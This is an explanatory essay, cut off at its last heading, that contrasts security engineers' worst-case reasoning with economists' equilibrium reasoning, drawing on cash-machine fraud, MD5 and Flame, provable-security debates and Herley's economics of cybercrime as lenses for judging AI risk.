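# Worst-case security reasoning and equilibrium reasoning as ways of judging AI risk

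## Two habits of judging risk, and where they come from

People who work in computer security and cryptography usually reason from the worst case, judging a system by the most damaging thing an opponent could make it do. Economists usually reason from equilibrium, asking what self-interested people will settle into doing and how good or bad the result is on average. Members of both professions now write about the risks of artificial intelligence, and they can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts because they apply different standards. Both standards are older than AI and are easier to see in a smaller example, such as a cash machine.

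Suppose a bank's cash machines handle 100 million withdrawals a year, and a flaw in their software makes a machine pay out £200 from the wrong account under a rare combination of circumstances. The combination comes up by chance once in a million withdrawals, so the bank can expect to lose £200 about 100 times a year, or £20,000. Repairing the machines would cost £2 million. An economist who looks at these figures would call the flaw a small expected loss and leave it alone, at least for this year. A security engineer would call the system broken, because anyone who learns the combination can produce it at will and show others how. If a few hundred thieves make 50,000 such withdrawals between them, the bank loses £10 million.

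*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) describes a flaw of roughly this kind at one of Britain's largest banks. The bank wanted its cash machines to keep paying out while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, where a machine could check it without contacting the bank. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine found that he could change the account number on his own card to someone else's, type his own PIN and take that person's money. He taught the trick to others. At least two criminal trials followed, and the bad publicity forced the bank to move to fully online processing. Honest customers do not rewrite their cards, so ordinary use might never have caused a loss that exposed the flaw.

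Security people call such a thief an adversary, meaning a party or search process that selects the circumstances in which a system fails. A threat model lists what the designers assume an attacker knows, wants and can do. The bank's threat model evidently left out a customer with a card encoder. Worst-case reasoning judges a plan by its result under the most damaging circumstances that the stated assumptions allow. Nobody designs a cash machine to survive every conceivable event, so the worst case is undefined until someone specifies which events to consider.

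The expected value of a plan is the average of its possible results, weighted by probability. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party gains by changing only its own choice. Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible result is best. The imaginary bank's decision is simple enough to illustrate these ideas.

| Cost to the bank this year | Thieves do not learn the trick | Thieves learn the trick |
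|---|---|---|
| Leave the flaw | £20,000 | £10 million |
| Repair the machines | £2 million | £2 million |

Maximin favours the repair, because a worst-case loss of £2 million is better than one of £10 million. To compare expected values, let *p* be the probability that thieves learn the trick this year. Leaving the flaw then costs, in millions of pounds, 0.02 × (1 − *p*) + 10*p* on average, which equals the price of the repair when *p* is about 0.2. Both rules favour the repair if the bank thinks *p* is higher than that, and they give different results only if it thinks *p* is lower.

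But *p*, unlike the chance of rain, depends on what thieves find worthwhile. If the equipment for rewriting cards costs more than anyone could hope to steal with it, nobody tries, and the flaw does no harm even though the worst case is just as bad. If the equipment is cheap, thieves keep stealing until the bank responds. Equilibrium reasoning means forecasting behaviour by asking which choices would be stable, given everyone's incentives. An economist who stopped at the £20,000 figure would have left it out.

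### Typical, average and equilibrium

People often confuse the typical, average and equilibrium outcomes when they say what "normally" happens. The imaginary bank loses nothing on a typical withdrawal and a fiftieth of a penny on average, though no single withdrawal ever costs it that amount. The equilibrium loss is what remains after thieves and the bank have adjusted to each other. It could be far above the old average if the trick spreads, or zero if the bank has gone online.

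Chip-and-PIN cards show how the confusion arises. In February 2010 four researchers announced, in the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge researchers show that the Chip and PIN system is vulnerable* (2010), that a device placed between a stolen card and the shop's terminal could make the terminal accept any PIN. They tested cards from most major UK banks, and all were vulnerable. Some in the industry replied that this was alarmist. WeLiveSecurity's *pin money* (2010), a post on a security vendor's blog, took a middle position. It said that chip and PIN had in general reduced the impact of physical attacks, and that nobody had proved criminals were using this one, but nobody had shown that they could not. These statements are all compatible, because the defenders were talking about losses so far and the researchers were talking about what an opponent could do.

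Losses so far can also be a poor guide to the level at which losses will settle. *Chip and PIN is Broken* (Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues) notes that chip and PIN cards reduced fraud at first, but criminals then adapted. Average losses from the early years would not have reflected that adaptation.

The average also depends on whose losses it includes. Anderson argues in *Liability and Computer Security* that banks use security mechanisms partly to transfer liability to their customers. If a terminal wrongly records that the correct PIN was entered, the cardholder will find it harder to get a refund. The bank's expected loss may then be small because somebody else is paying, and a calculation that counts only the bank's losses would miss this.

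### The security habit

Modern cryptography starts from a rule by Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. His *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second, now famous, is that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that security must rest on the choice of keys alone and that designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public.

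Kerckhoffs thought that a cipher the enemy could break in three or four hours was not good enough for war. His opponents argued, reasonably, that it was, because orders in war only matter for about that long. Kerckhoffs answered that a besieged commander writing to the army coming to relieve him needs secrecy for much longer than a day, and that once the enemy has broken one message, he can read every later message in the same key at once. His opponents also said that an army could change its key, but Kerckhoffs thought it a mistake to count on that through a long campaign.

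Kerckhoffs's reason for giving up secret systems is closer to an estimate of likelihood than the principle's later reputation suggests. He wrote that one need not imagine traitors, because if too many people hold the secret tables or devices, any engagement in which one of them takes part may compromise the system. In an invented example, 100 officers carry the device, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of losing it to the enemy during a campaign. The chance that the enemy captures at least one device is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Assuming that the enemy will have the device is then a reasonable prediction as well as a precaution.

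When Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, developed a mathematical theory of secrecy in the 1940s, he also assumed that the enemy knows the system and lacks only the key. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, he called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic".

"Programming Satan's Computer", by Anderson and Needham, distinguishes malicious failure from accidental failure. It compares guarding against accidents to programming Murphy's computer, after the law that whatever can go wrong will. When an opponent controls the network, the engineer is instead programming Satan's computer, which gives subtly wrong answers at the most inconvenient moment. If two safeguards each fail by accident on one day in a thousand, independently, they fail together on one day in a million. That figure doesn't apply to a thief who can disable both, because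 he can choose to do so on the same day.

One of Anderson and Needham's examples was a three-message exchange that Needham himself had published with Michael Schroeder in 1978. It was meant to let two parties, Alice and Bob, prove their identities to each other, but for seventeen years nobody noticed that it let in an impostor. Charlie waits for Alice to open a conversation with him, re-encrypts her greeting for Bob as if she had sent it to him, and gets her to answer the challenge that Bob sends back. Bob then believes he is talking to Alice. Anderson and Needham compare this to a way of beating a grandmaster at postal chess, which is to play two grandmasters at once, one as white and one as black, and pass the moves between them. A power cut or line fault is unlikely to produce that sequence of messages, so testing against accidents would not have found the flaw.

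Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer, used the contrast to describe a habit of mind. In *The Security Mindset*, a 2008 essay on Schneier on Security, he recalls a toy ant farm that came with a card you could fill in with your address to have the company post you live ants. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, while Schneier was struck that the company would send them to any address you gave it. He argues that good engineering involves thinking about how things can be made to work, while the security mindset involves thinking about how they can be made to fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky later used the phrase "security mindset" in arguments about AI.

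Some of the essay's readers objected that good engineers, such as bridge designers, have to think about failure all the time. Another reader replied that engineers mostly study failures with unintelligent causes, such as floods and lightning, whereas security people study failures that somebody causes on purpose. I see no reason to think this distinction is sharp. The same reader conceded that natural mishaps are often orders of magnitude more common than malicious ones, so in practice it can be wiser to listen to the engineer.

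Evidence from the security profession shows that imagining a brilliant enemy can mislead. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson surveyed how retail banking systems had failed and concluded that the designers' usual threat model was wrong, because most frauds came from implementation errors and management failures, and few from code-breaking or other technical attacks. In one prepayment electricity meter system, for example, the designers protected the amount of credit on each token from attackers but forgot to protect the tariff. People could therefore make tokens priced at a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which kept a meter running almost forever.

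### The economic habit

Economists usually average utility, a measure of how much a result matters to the person who gets it, rather than money. The idea follows work that Daniel Bernoulli published in 1738. For example, a trader who owns £10,000 and values wealth by its square root might face a one-in-ten chance of losing £9,900. Her expected loss is £990. Her expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91, which is the utility of having £8,281 for certain, so she would pay up to £1,719 to remove the risk. A strict follower of maximin would pay up to £9,900. Expected utility thus gives extra weight to bad results without basing the decision on the worst one alone.

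When the result depends on what other people choose, economists also need to forecast those choices. Katz's *Bridging Game Theory and Cryptography* explains the standard tool, the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. A player's best response is the action that gives her the most, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, everyone is playing a best response to everyone else, so no one has reason to change their action. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random between actions.

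Nothing in the definition makes an equilibrium good for anybody. In one of Katz's games each of two players can choose a generous or a guarded action, to give the choices names, with these payoffs (the row player's comes first):

| | Column generous | Column guarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Row generous** | 10, 10 | 1, 1 |
| **Row guarded** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to be generous, and they get 10 each. But being guarded never leaves the row player worse off, and it leaves her better off if the column player is guarded too, so she may well choose it. The column player expects this and also chooses to be guarded. They then get only 2 each, and this is also an equilibrium.

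Economists also average over a known distribution, and auction design shows why this is hard to do without. A seller posts a price *p* for one item and believes that the buyer's valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The item sells with probability 1 − *p*, so expected revenue is *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at a price of one half. If the seller instead wants a worst-case guarantee that revenue will always come within some fixed factor of what the buyer would have been willing to pay, no price can provide it, because the buyer might value the item at slightly less than any positive price and walk away, leaving revenue of zero. Roughgarden (2010), in *How To Think About Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, points out that a naive worst-case test of this sort makes all auctions look equally bad. Roughgarden, a computer scientist, went on to look for better tests that fall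 between the worst case and the average. He also describes the economic literature on designing such mechanisms as largely average-case, and presents worst-case guarantees as something computer science can add.

### Why the habits persist

Each habit suits the problems its profession usually faces. A cryptographer publishes a design that strangers will attack for years. They need only one flaw, and whoever finds it can share it, so any estimate of how often people will try the attack is out of date once someone writes the method down. Protection can also take little effort. Adding the parties' names to the messages repaired the flaw in Needham and Schroeder's exchange. An economist setting an insurance premium or designing an auction deals with many people who are pursuing their own interests and don't want to wreck the scheme. She often has records of their past behavior, and guarding against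 every possibility would use up the budget.

According to Katz, cryptographers traditionally assume that some parties follow the rules honestly and that others may do anything, while game theorists assume that everyone is self-interested. Neither assumption is stricter in every respect, because game theorists trust nobody to follow the rules against their own interest but do not have to guard against people who would hurt themselves to do damage.

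These are tendencies, and each profession uses the other's tools. Shannon defined perfect secrecy using probability. After intercepting a message, the enemy must assign the same probabilities to its possible meanings as before. Suppose he thinks it 70 per cent likely that a one-word order reads "attack" and 30 per cent likely that it reads "wait", and the sender flips a fair coin to decide whether to swap the two words. If "attack" arrives, it was either a true "attack" (0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35) or a swapped "wait" (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15). The chance that the order is to attack is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15), still 70 per cent. This holds even if the enemy knows the whole scheme and has unlimited time, so the reasoning combines a worst-case assumption about him with probabilities for the coin, which he does not control.

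Maximin has a long history in economics. Shannon compared his assumption about the enemy to the game theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in which a player supposes that the opponent will find out her strategy. If the opponent gains whatever she loses, her best choice is the maximin strategy, the one whose worst result is least bad. Some models also combine mostly self-interested players with a few malicious ones in the same game. Katz remarks that treating a player as malicious amounts, to some extent, to treating that player's utilities as completely unknown.

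## How security reasoning turns a possible failure into a design requirement

When a security engineer learns that a system could fail, she usually starts by asking whether anyone the threat model allows for could cause the failure, rather than estimating how often it will happen. If someone could, she has to change the design or admit that the system is safe against fewer people than she had claimed. For the British bank's cash machines, the requirement would have been that no customer with a card encoder could take money from someone else's account, even if none had yet tried.

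The designer first states the threat model, then requires the system to be safe against every attacker who fits it, including those whose methods she has not imagined. She can't test the system against all of them, so she looks for an argument that any successful attack would contradict one of a few explicit assumptions. Finally, she tries to redesign the system so that it needs fewer assumptions.

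*AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI, compares security design with building a bridge. A bridge builder has to find one design that stays up, while a security designer has to find one that withstands every attack within an opponent's reach. That requirement makes security design harder than most engineering. Surviving every attack so far is evidence that a design will survive the next one, but it doesn't prove it.

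### What cryptographers try to prove

Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, list the parts of a security proof: an exact description of the system, a definition of the attacker, the assumptions, and an argument that a successful attack would show that one of the assumptions is false. The definition of the attacker covers his goal, his access to the system and his computing power. In a common definition, the attacker knows that a ciphertext hides one of two messages and has to say which. He can be right half the time by guessing, so cryptographers count only how far his success rate exceeds one half, which they call his advantage.

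Cryptographers then require that no efficient attacker has more than a negligible advantage. Let *n* be the length of the key in bits. An attacker is efficient if his running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. An advantage is negligible if, for every fixed power *c*, it is below 1/*n*ᶜ for all sufficiently large *n*. So 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/*n*³ is not. An efficient attacker with a 1/*n*³ chance of success has time to try *n*³ times and should then expect to succeed about once, whereas no feasible number of attempts makes up for a chance of 2⁻ⁿ when *n* is large. Shannon's perfect secrecy held even against an enemy with unlimited time. The modern definition gives that up so that people can use short keys many times.

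The definition describes what happens as keys get longer, so an engineer still has to calculate the risk for a particular key length. An attacker who tests a billion keys a second can test about 3 × 10¹⁶ in a year. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys, so his chance of finding the right one in that time is roughly 1 in 10²². He could test every 40-bit key in less than 20 minutes. Koblitz and Menezes point out that the number of users matters too, because an attacker can often target all of them with about as much work as targeting one. If he has a one-in-a-billion chance against each of 100 million users, his chance of getting into at least one account is nearly 10 per cent.

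A reduction is an argument that links an attack to an assumption, and one from the 1970s can be worked by hand. In a scheme due to Michael Rabin, the public key is a number *N*, the product of two secret primes. The sender squares the message, divides by *N* and transmits the remainder, so an eavesdropper must find a square root to read it. Anyone who can do this reliably can also factor *N*. For example, someone trying to factor *N* = 21 could pick 5, whose square is 25, and give the attacker the remainder, 4. Four numbers below 21 have squares that leave a remainder of 4, namely 2, 5, 16 and 19. The attacker cannot tell which one was picked, so half the time he will answer 2 or 19. If he answers 2, the difference from 5 is 3, which divides 21. If he answers 19, the difference is 14, which shares the factor 7 with 21. If he answers 5 or 16, one picks another number and asks again. Despite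 a long search, nobody has found a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer, so there is probably no fast way for an eavesdropper to read Rabin's messages either.

Not every reduction is as efficient. Suppose a reduction has to run a one-hour attack a million times to solve the hard problem. Solving the problem this way would take about 114 years, which may not contradict anything people believe about its difficulty, so the proof does not rule out the one-hour attack. Koblitz and Menezes call this a tightness gap, and argue that it can make a correct proof meaningless for the key sizes people use.

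### Rare failures and the people who look for them

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a 2017 fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a short, clear argument for ignoring how rare a failure is. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, works on AI safety at MIRI. In the dialogue, Coral, a computer security professional, explains to Amber, a philanthropist, why security is a separate subject from getting programs to work.

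Coral imagines a system that takes one kilobyte of input at a time. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the system misbehave, and that it receives a billion random inputs a second. Each input has a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of being harmful, so the average wait for a harmful one is 10²²⁹¹ seconds. The universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Random testing would almost certainly never find the fault, and neither would ordinary users. But an attacker who understands the system may be able to work out one of the harmful inputs and send it.

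How an attacker might find a harmful input depends on the fault. Suppose the harmful inputs are those that begin with a particular string of 958 bytes, which leaves roughly the right number of them. An attacker who can read the program can copy the string out of it. One who can't may still be able to work it out if the machine takes slightly longer to respond each time he gets another byte right. He then needs at most 256 guesses per byte, or about 245,000 in total, which take less than a millisecond at a billion guesses a second.

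Rarity protects a system when attackers have no shortcut to finding the rare input. A strong password is a rare input with a large effect, and it works because an attacker who has guessed half of it correctly learns nothing from the login screen. A rare fault is therefore not always dangerous, but an engineer needs some reason other than its rarity to think it safe.

Amber takes this to mean that the programmer is in a battle of wits with someone who may be cleverer. Coral says this is almost right, but that the important thing is the optimisation, the systematic selection of inputs that lead to strange results. If a system had no harmful inputs, the enemy's cleverness would not matter. Yudkowsky wrote with future AI systems in mind, though whether the argument applies to a trained model is disputed.

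### Parrying attacks and removing assumptions

Coral divides the security mindset into two skills. The easier one, which she calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking them. The harder one is noticing what the system's safety depends on and arranging for it to depend on less. Her example is a file of users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that an intruder will read the file, so he puts it in a specially protected part of the disk, then encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere. Amber thinks this must be safer, since a thief now has to steal two things.

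Coral asks why he should stop there, when he could hide seven keys in seven places. The extra keys add little, because an intruder's chances of getting each one are not independent. An intruder who can read the disk directly gets all seven, and the extra code for hiding them may contain the bug that lets him in. As long as the computer can reconstruct the passwords, an intruder may be able to make it do so.

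The better solution is to store no passwords. A one-way hash function turns a password into a short string, and nobody knows how to recover the password from it. The computer stores only the string. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored string. A thief who copies the file gets only strings that won't work as passwords. Coral would still make the file hard to read, in case the hash function has a secret weakness, but that wouldn't be her first defense.

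The MIRI dialogue also suggests writing down the facts that make the system safe and asking whether one believes each of them. "Nobody can guess the password" doesn't help, because it only restates the hope. Coral prefers two claims, that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes it as hard to guess as a random choice from 2⁵⁰ possibilities, and that no attacker makes more than a trillion guesses. If both are true, an attacker has less than one chance in a thousand of succeeding. She then breaks the second claim into three: the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so these limits allow about 780 billion guesses, which is under a trillion.

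The calculation also assumes that the attacker has to use the login screen. A thief with a copy of the hashed file can test guesses on his own computers. At a billion guesses a second, he passes a trillion in 17 minutes and has tried all 2⁵⁰ possibilities in 13 days. Hashing therefore removes the need to keep the file secret only if the passwords can withstand such a search, which is one reason designers choose deliberately slow hash functions.

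Coral puts truth before simplicity, saying it is better to rely on two true assumptions than on one false one. She answers "Maaaybe?" when Amber asks whether the exercise teaches the deeper skill.

### MD5, from 2004 to 2012

Coral advises fixing a weakness without waiting for someone to show that it matters. The history of the hash function MD5 is a good test of this advice, because experts argued in print about whether to wait.

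MD5, which Ronald Rivest designed in 1991, reduces a document of any length to a 128-bit hash. When an authority signs a document digitally, it signs this hash, so two documents with the same hash, known as a collision, share a signature. Collisions must exist because there are more possible documents than hashes, but finding one should take about 2⁶⁴ attempts. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues found a much faster way, and by the following year another researcher could produce a collision in eight hours on an ordinary computer.

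The obvious worry was certificates, the signed documents a browser uses to check that it is talking to the right website. In early 2005 researchers constructed two certificates with the same hash, but both named the same person and differed only in the public key. In *Attacks on Cryptographic Hashes in Internet Protocols*, Hoffman and Schneier (2005) wrote that this would probably not help an attacker in any real-world case, and they called the best use they could think of "far-fetched". They listed seven ways internet protocols use hashes and thought collisions threatened only two.

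Schneier and Hoffman agreed that the internet should move away from MD5 in an orderly way but disagreed about what to do immediately. Schneier wanted everyone to start moving to a stronger function, SHA-256, and quoted a saying from the US National Security Agency that attacks always get better. Hoffman thought this might be unwise because nobody had shown that the attacks had any discernible effect in the real world, it was not clear which replacement would last, and changing over would cause confusion and incompatibility. He said he would change his mind if a practical attack appeared before the experts had settled on a successor.

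A practical attack appeared in 2008. The year before, Marc Stevens had worked out how to give two documents the same MD5 hash even if they began with completely different text. Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008), in *MD5 considered harmful today*, used this method to prepare two certificates with the same hash. One was an ordinary website certificate, which they asked a commercial authority to sign. The other made its holder an authority too. They copied the signature from the first to the second, and could then vouch for any website to any common browser. Finney (2008), summarising the work in a mailing-list post of the same title, reported that they had found the collision with 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. Six authorities were still using MD5, and about 9,000 of the 30,000 certificates the team had collected were signed with it.

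In May 2012 investigators discovered Flame, spyware that had mostly infected computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It spread by posing as a Microsoft security update with a valid signature. *Counter-Cryptanalysis* (Stevens, 2013) explains that Microsoft had known about MD5's weaknesses and had been working to replace it since at least 2008, but had overlooked a service that issued software licences. Flame's makers got that service to sign a harmless-looking certificate, then moved the signature to a harmful one. CWI, the Dutch research institute where Stevens worked, announced that Flame's makers had used a new variant of the published method, and that designing it had needed "world-class cryptanalysis".

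Hoffman and Schneier were right that the 2005 attack was of little use, but it would have been a mistake to assume that no one would ever find a better one. Hoffman's plan to wait for a practical attack also depended on people being able to switch quickly once warned, but Microsoft missed one use of MD5 for more than three years after the 2008 demonstration.

The Flame case has limits as evidence. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) notes that on versions of Windows older than Vista, the attackers could have signed their code without a collision because of a separate flaw in the licensing certificates. Flame was discovered eight years after the first collisions, and a cryptography specialist told Communications of the ACM that the attack was very probably the work of a well-resourced state. People also remember MD5 because attackers exploited it, so the case is little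 help in estimating how many "theoretical" weaknesses are never exploited.

The repairs illustrate Coral's distinction. In 2005, Hoffman and Schneier had suggested that authorities put unpredictable serial numbers in certificates, since an attacker has to know the exact contents in advance to prepare a collision. This blocks the attack but leaves the weak hash in place, and Sotirov and colleagues called it a band-aid. After Flame, Microsoft moved its licensing certificates to a separate hierarchy that Windows does not trust for signing code. The new certificates used SHA-1, another hash function that had worried cryptographers since 2005, but a forger who broke it could have obtained only a licence and could not have impersonated a Windows update.

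### Attacks that the proof leaves out

Rabin's scheme also shows that a system can be broken even when its security proof is correct. The reduction gives the attacker a number and uses the square root he returns to factor the modulus. Suppose the attacker can send numbers to the owner of the key and see how she decrypts them. He picks 5, sends her 4 (the square of 5 modulo 21), gets back 2 and factors 21. The same steps that prove the scheme safe against an eavesdropper let him break it. The proof doesn't cover this attack because its threat model left out decryption requests.

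This has happened repeatedly in TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. According to Koblitz and Menezes, Hugo Krawczyk proved in 2001 that the protocol's way of combining encryption with authentication was secure, but his model omitted the padding that brings messages up to a standard length. In 2003 four researchers recovered parts of messages by sending altered versions and timing the rejections. The delay differed slightly depending on whether the padding or the authentication tag was bad. A new version of TLS in 2006 removed most of this timing difference, and its designers thought the rest was too small to exploit. In 2011 another team proved a security result that assumed attackers cannot tell why a message was rejected, and warned that the result might not apply if they could. In 2013 an attack used the remaining timing difference.

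Bluetooth, the short-range radio standard, had a similar gap. When two devices pair, each sends the other a point with two coordinates, *x* and *y*, from which they compute a shared key. Each then displays a six-digit number, and the owner checks that the numbers match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof of security for this procedure. His model assumed that the six digits depended on both coordinates, but real devices computed them using only *x*. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an attacker between the devices could change both *y* coordinates to zero without changing the digits. One time in four, both devices would then compute a key of zero, which the attacker would also know.

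Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had begun criticising such proofs long before this. Their paper *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004) argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics has limited relevance to cryptography and often leads to confusing and misleading papers. The *Journal of Cryptology* published a version in 2007 with an *Editor's Note* saying that some cryptographers thought the paper unsuitable for the journal.

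In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist of cryptography, called Koblitz and Menezes's claims about provable security "utterly wrong". He argued that cryptography needs rigour more than other fields do, because a designer's intuitions come from typical conditions and an attacker will push the system into untypical ones. The attacker also acts after the designer has finished, so Goldreich thought it made little sense to assume anything about his strategy, and that the only justifiable assumptions concerned his computing ability. Goldreich accepted that proofs rest on unproved assumptions, but wanted those to be simple, since it is easier to judge whether factoring is hard than whether a complicated protocol is secure. He also disliked the phrase "provable security", arguing that a researcher who can't establish that a system is secure should call its security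 a conjecture.

The timing attacks are a problem for Goldreich's position, because the attackers needed a clock but no unusual computing ability. He could answer that the definitions were incomplete, and that a clear definition at least lets people see what it left out. In the Bluetooth case, one can point to the exact line where the proof and the product differ. But Koblitz and Menezes worry that the word "proof" discourages people from looking for such differences, so they prefer "argument".

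Their other complaint is that designers who have a proof may be tempted to remove defences. Krawczyk left a checking step out of his version of the MQV key-exchange protocol because his proof did not seem to need it. The step blocked a known attack, and some versions of the new protocol turned out to be vulnerable to that attack. Menezes had helped to design MQV, so he was not a neutral judge, but the example is relevant to Coral's advice. Removing an assumption makes a system safer, but removing a safeguard because the proof doesn't use it adds the assumption that the proof covers everything.

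The two sides are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Koblitz and Menezes grant that proofs make authors precise, rule out whole classes of attack and sometimes reveal a weak point when they fail. *Breaking provably secure systems* (2010), a post on the theorist Richard Lipton's blog, conceded that Koblitz had made some serious points. It described a designer who wanted to prove that his operating system leaked no information. The formula he had chosen to express this was a theorem of set theory, true of any function, so a proof of it would have shown nothing about his operating system.

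### Fixing it after launch

Another objection is that people can build a system first and learn to defend it later. In the MIRI dialogue, Coral says that people without the security mindset always fail at security if the system is at all complex. Critics have cited PayPal as a counterexample. The payments company did not expect fraud to be a problem when it started, and it succeeded largely because it became good at fighting it. They add that new companies often have good reason to put off heavy security work, since their first product may change completely or disappear.

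It seems better to accept PayPal as a counterexample to "always" than to reply, as Yudkowsky could, that its engineers must have had the mindset all along. That reply would make the claim very hard to test, since the only evidence that they had the mindset would be their success. Waiting probably worked because fraud against a payments company arrives one transaction at a time, and the company can see it in its accounts. If the company loses £50,000 a month for six months while its engineers learn what thieves do, it loses £300,000, which may be less than the cost of designing against every thief in advance and launching a year late. Even Schneier, who did much to popularise the security mindset, has criticised worst-case thinking as a general guide to decisions.

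Waiting works much less well when the defenders can't see the attack or can't undo it. The certificate that Flame used had a start date of February 2010, more than two years before anyone outside noticed the spyware. If an enemy records a general's encrypted messages and later breaks the key, changing the key protects only future messages.

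## How equilibrium reasoning turns incentives into a forecast

Whether a company can safely wait to fix a flaw depends partly on what thieves will do in the meantime. An economist tries to predict that from what the thieves stand to gain.

### From incentives to a prediction

The analyst first lists the parties and what each wants and can do. She then works out each party's best response to the others' possible choices and looks for an equilibrium. Finally, she changes an incentive or a rule and works out where the parties would settle next. This last step is usually the useful one, since people want to know what a new fine or lock will achieve.

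Suppose a bank refunds any customer who reports a £500 cash withdrawal that she did not make. Some customers may lie, but the bank can investigate a claim for £20. An investigation always exposes a lie, and the liar then pays a £1,500 fine. If the bank investigated every claim, nobody would lie and the investigations would waste money. If it investigated none, customers could lie without risk. Neither situation can last. In equilibrium, 4 per cent of claims are false and the bank investigates a quarter of all claims. At those rates, the bank breaks even on an investigation, because 4 per cent of £500 is £20, and a dishonest customer breaks even on a lie, because a three-quarters chance of gaining £500 balances a one-quarter chance of losing £1,500.

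Now the government doubles the fine to £3,000. In the new equilibrium, 4 per cent of claims are still false, because the bank's break-even point depends on the costs of an investigation and a refund, which remain £20 and £500. The customer's break-even point, however, falls to one claim in seven being investigated. The bank therefore investigates about 14 per cent of claims instead of 25, so the heavier fine saves it money on investigators. Halving the cost of an investigation would reduce false claims to 2 per cent.

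The forecast describes how people behave once the bank and its customers have adjusted to the new fine. Lying probably falls just after the fine doubles, and rises again only when the bank investigates less and customers notice. The calculation also assumes that enough customers would lie if it paid. If most people are too honest for false claims ever to reach 4 per cent, the bank should stop investigating and put up with the few who cheat.

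### What attackers can afford

Most internet users neglect most security advice and still get through the year unharmed, which is hard to explain if attackers use every weakness they can find. Florêncio and Herley, in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), explain that someone who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average, including the cost of failed attempts. One of their examples is guessing that a password is the name of the user's dog. Suppose, using invented figures, that finding out a dog's name takes £2 of labour, and that the name opens one account in 10,000, from which a thief gets £500. A million attempts would cost him £2 million and bring in £50,000. Attacking only the 100 users whose accounts the name opens would be profitable, but he has no cheap way to find them.

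Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, set out the argument more fully in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016). The traditional threat model has one defender and one attacker who keeps trying until something works, so the defender must block everything. Herley points out that this model can't describe two billion internet users at once, because even two million attackers would each have a thousand users to target.

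Herley therefore divides attacks by how their costs grow with the number of victims. An attacker can send a fraudulent email to twice as many people for little more money, so everyone needs protection from such attacks. Attacks that take effort for each victim, such as researching her life or standing near her screen, are worthwhile only if the attacker can identify good targets. If one person in 10,000 is a good target and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, he must find a visible sign about 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. For comparison, a positive mammogram is about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, according to figures Herley cites, and doctors have had decades of data to work with.

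The difficulty grows quickly as good targets become rarer. Signs that are right nine times in ten when one person in 100 is worth attacking are right less than one time in 100 when only one person in 100,000 is. (Herley puts the second figure at about one in 1,000, but he seems to have used an approximation that doesn't hold for a probability as high as nine in ten.)

A thief who gets into an account must still turn access into money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so he needs a "mule", often an unwitting one, who receives the stolen money and sends it on in a way that can't be reversed. A mule can make one or two transfers before the bank notices. Herley concludes that the shortage of mules limits this kind of theft more than a shortage of stolen passwords does. An engineer looking only for technical weaknesses would probably try to protect the passwords.

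He also suggests that banks create decoy accounts. If a thief breaks even with one success in 20 attempts, and the bank adds a convincing fake for every real account, the thief will succeed only once in 40 attempts and lose money. Each real account is as easy to break into as before, so a designer who required every account to withstand attack would see no improvement.

Florêncio and Herley explain why most people escape harm, which is slightly different from showing that most known weaknesses go unused. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams studied which weaknesses attackers use. Writing a reliable attack on a piece of software takes a lot of work up front, so they predicted that mass attackers would mostly use one weakness per software version, prefer the easy ones and be slow to take up new ones. Data on two million attack signatures fitted these predictions.

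The forecast can change quickly when costs change. If a language model could find dogs' names for a penny each, the million attempts would cost £10,000 and the thief would make £40,000, even though the passwords would be no weaker. Something similar has happened with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until she pays. Herley mentioned it as a possible way to make money, limited by people keeping backups. It has since become a major criminal business, helped by cryptocurrencies, which let victims make irreversible payments without a mule.

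Profit also does little to predict the behavior of attackers who aren't after money. Herley discusses the journalist Matt Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiped several of his devices. Honan felt lucky that they had not gone on to his bank account. Herley replies that they would probably have been disappointed if they had tried. He may be right, but they had wiped the devices anyway. Herley limits his argument to financially motivated crime and accepts the stricter threat model for systems that need high assurance.

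### What defenders should spend

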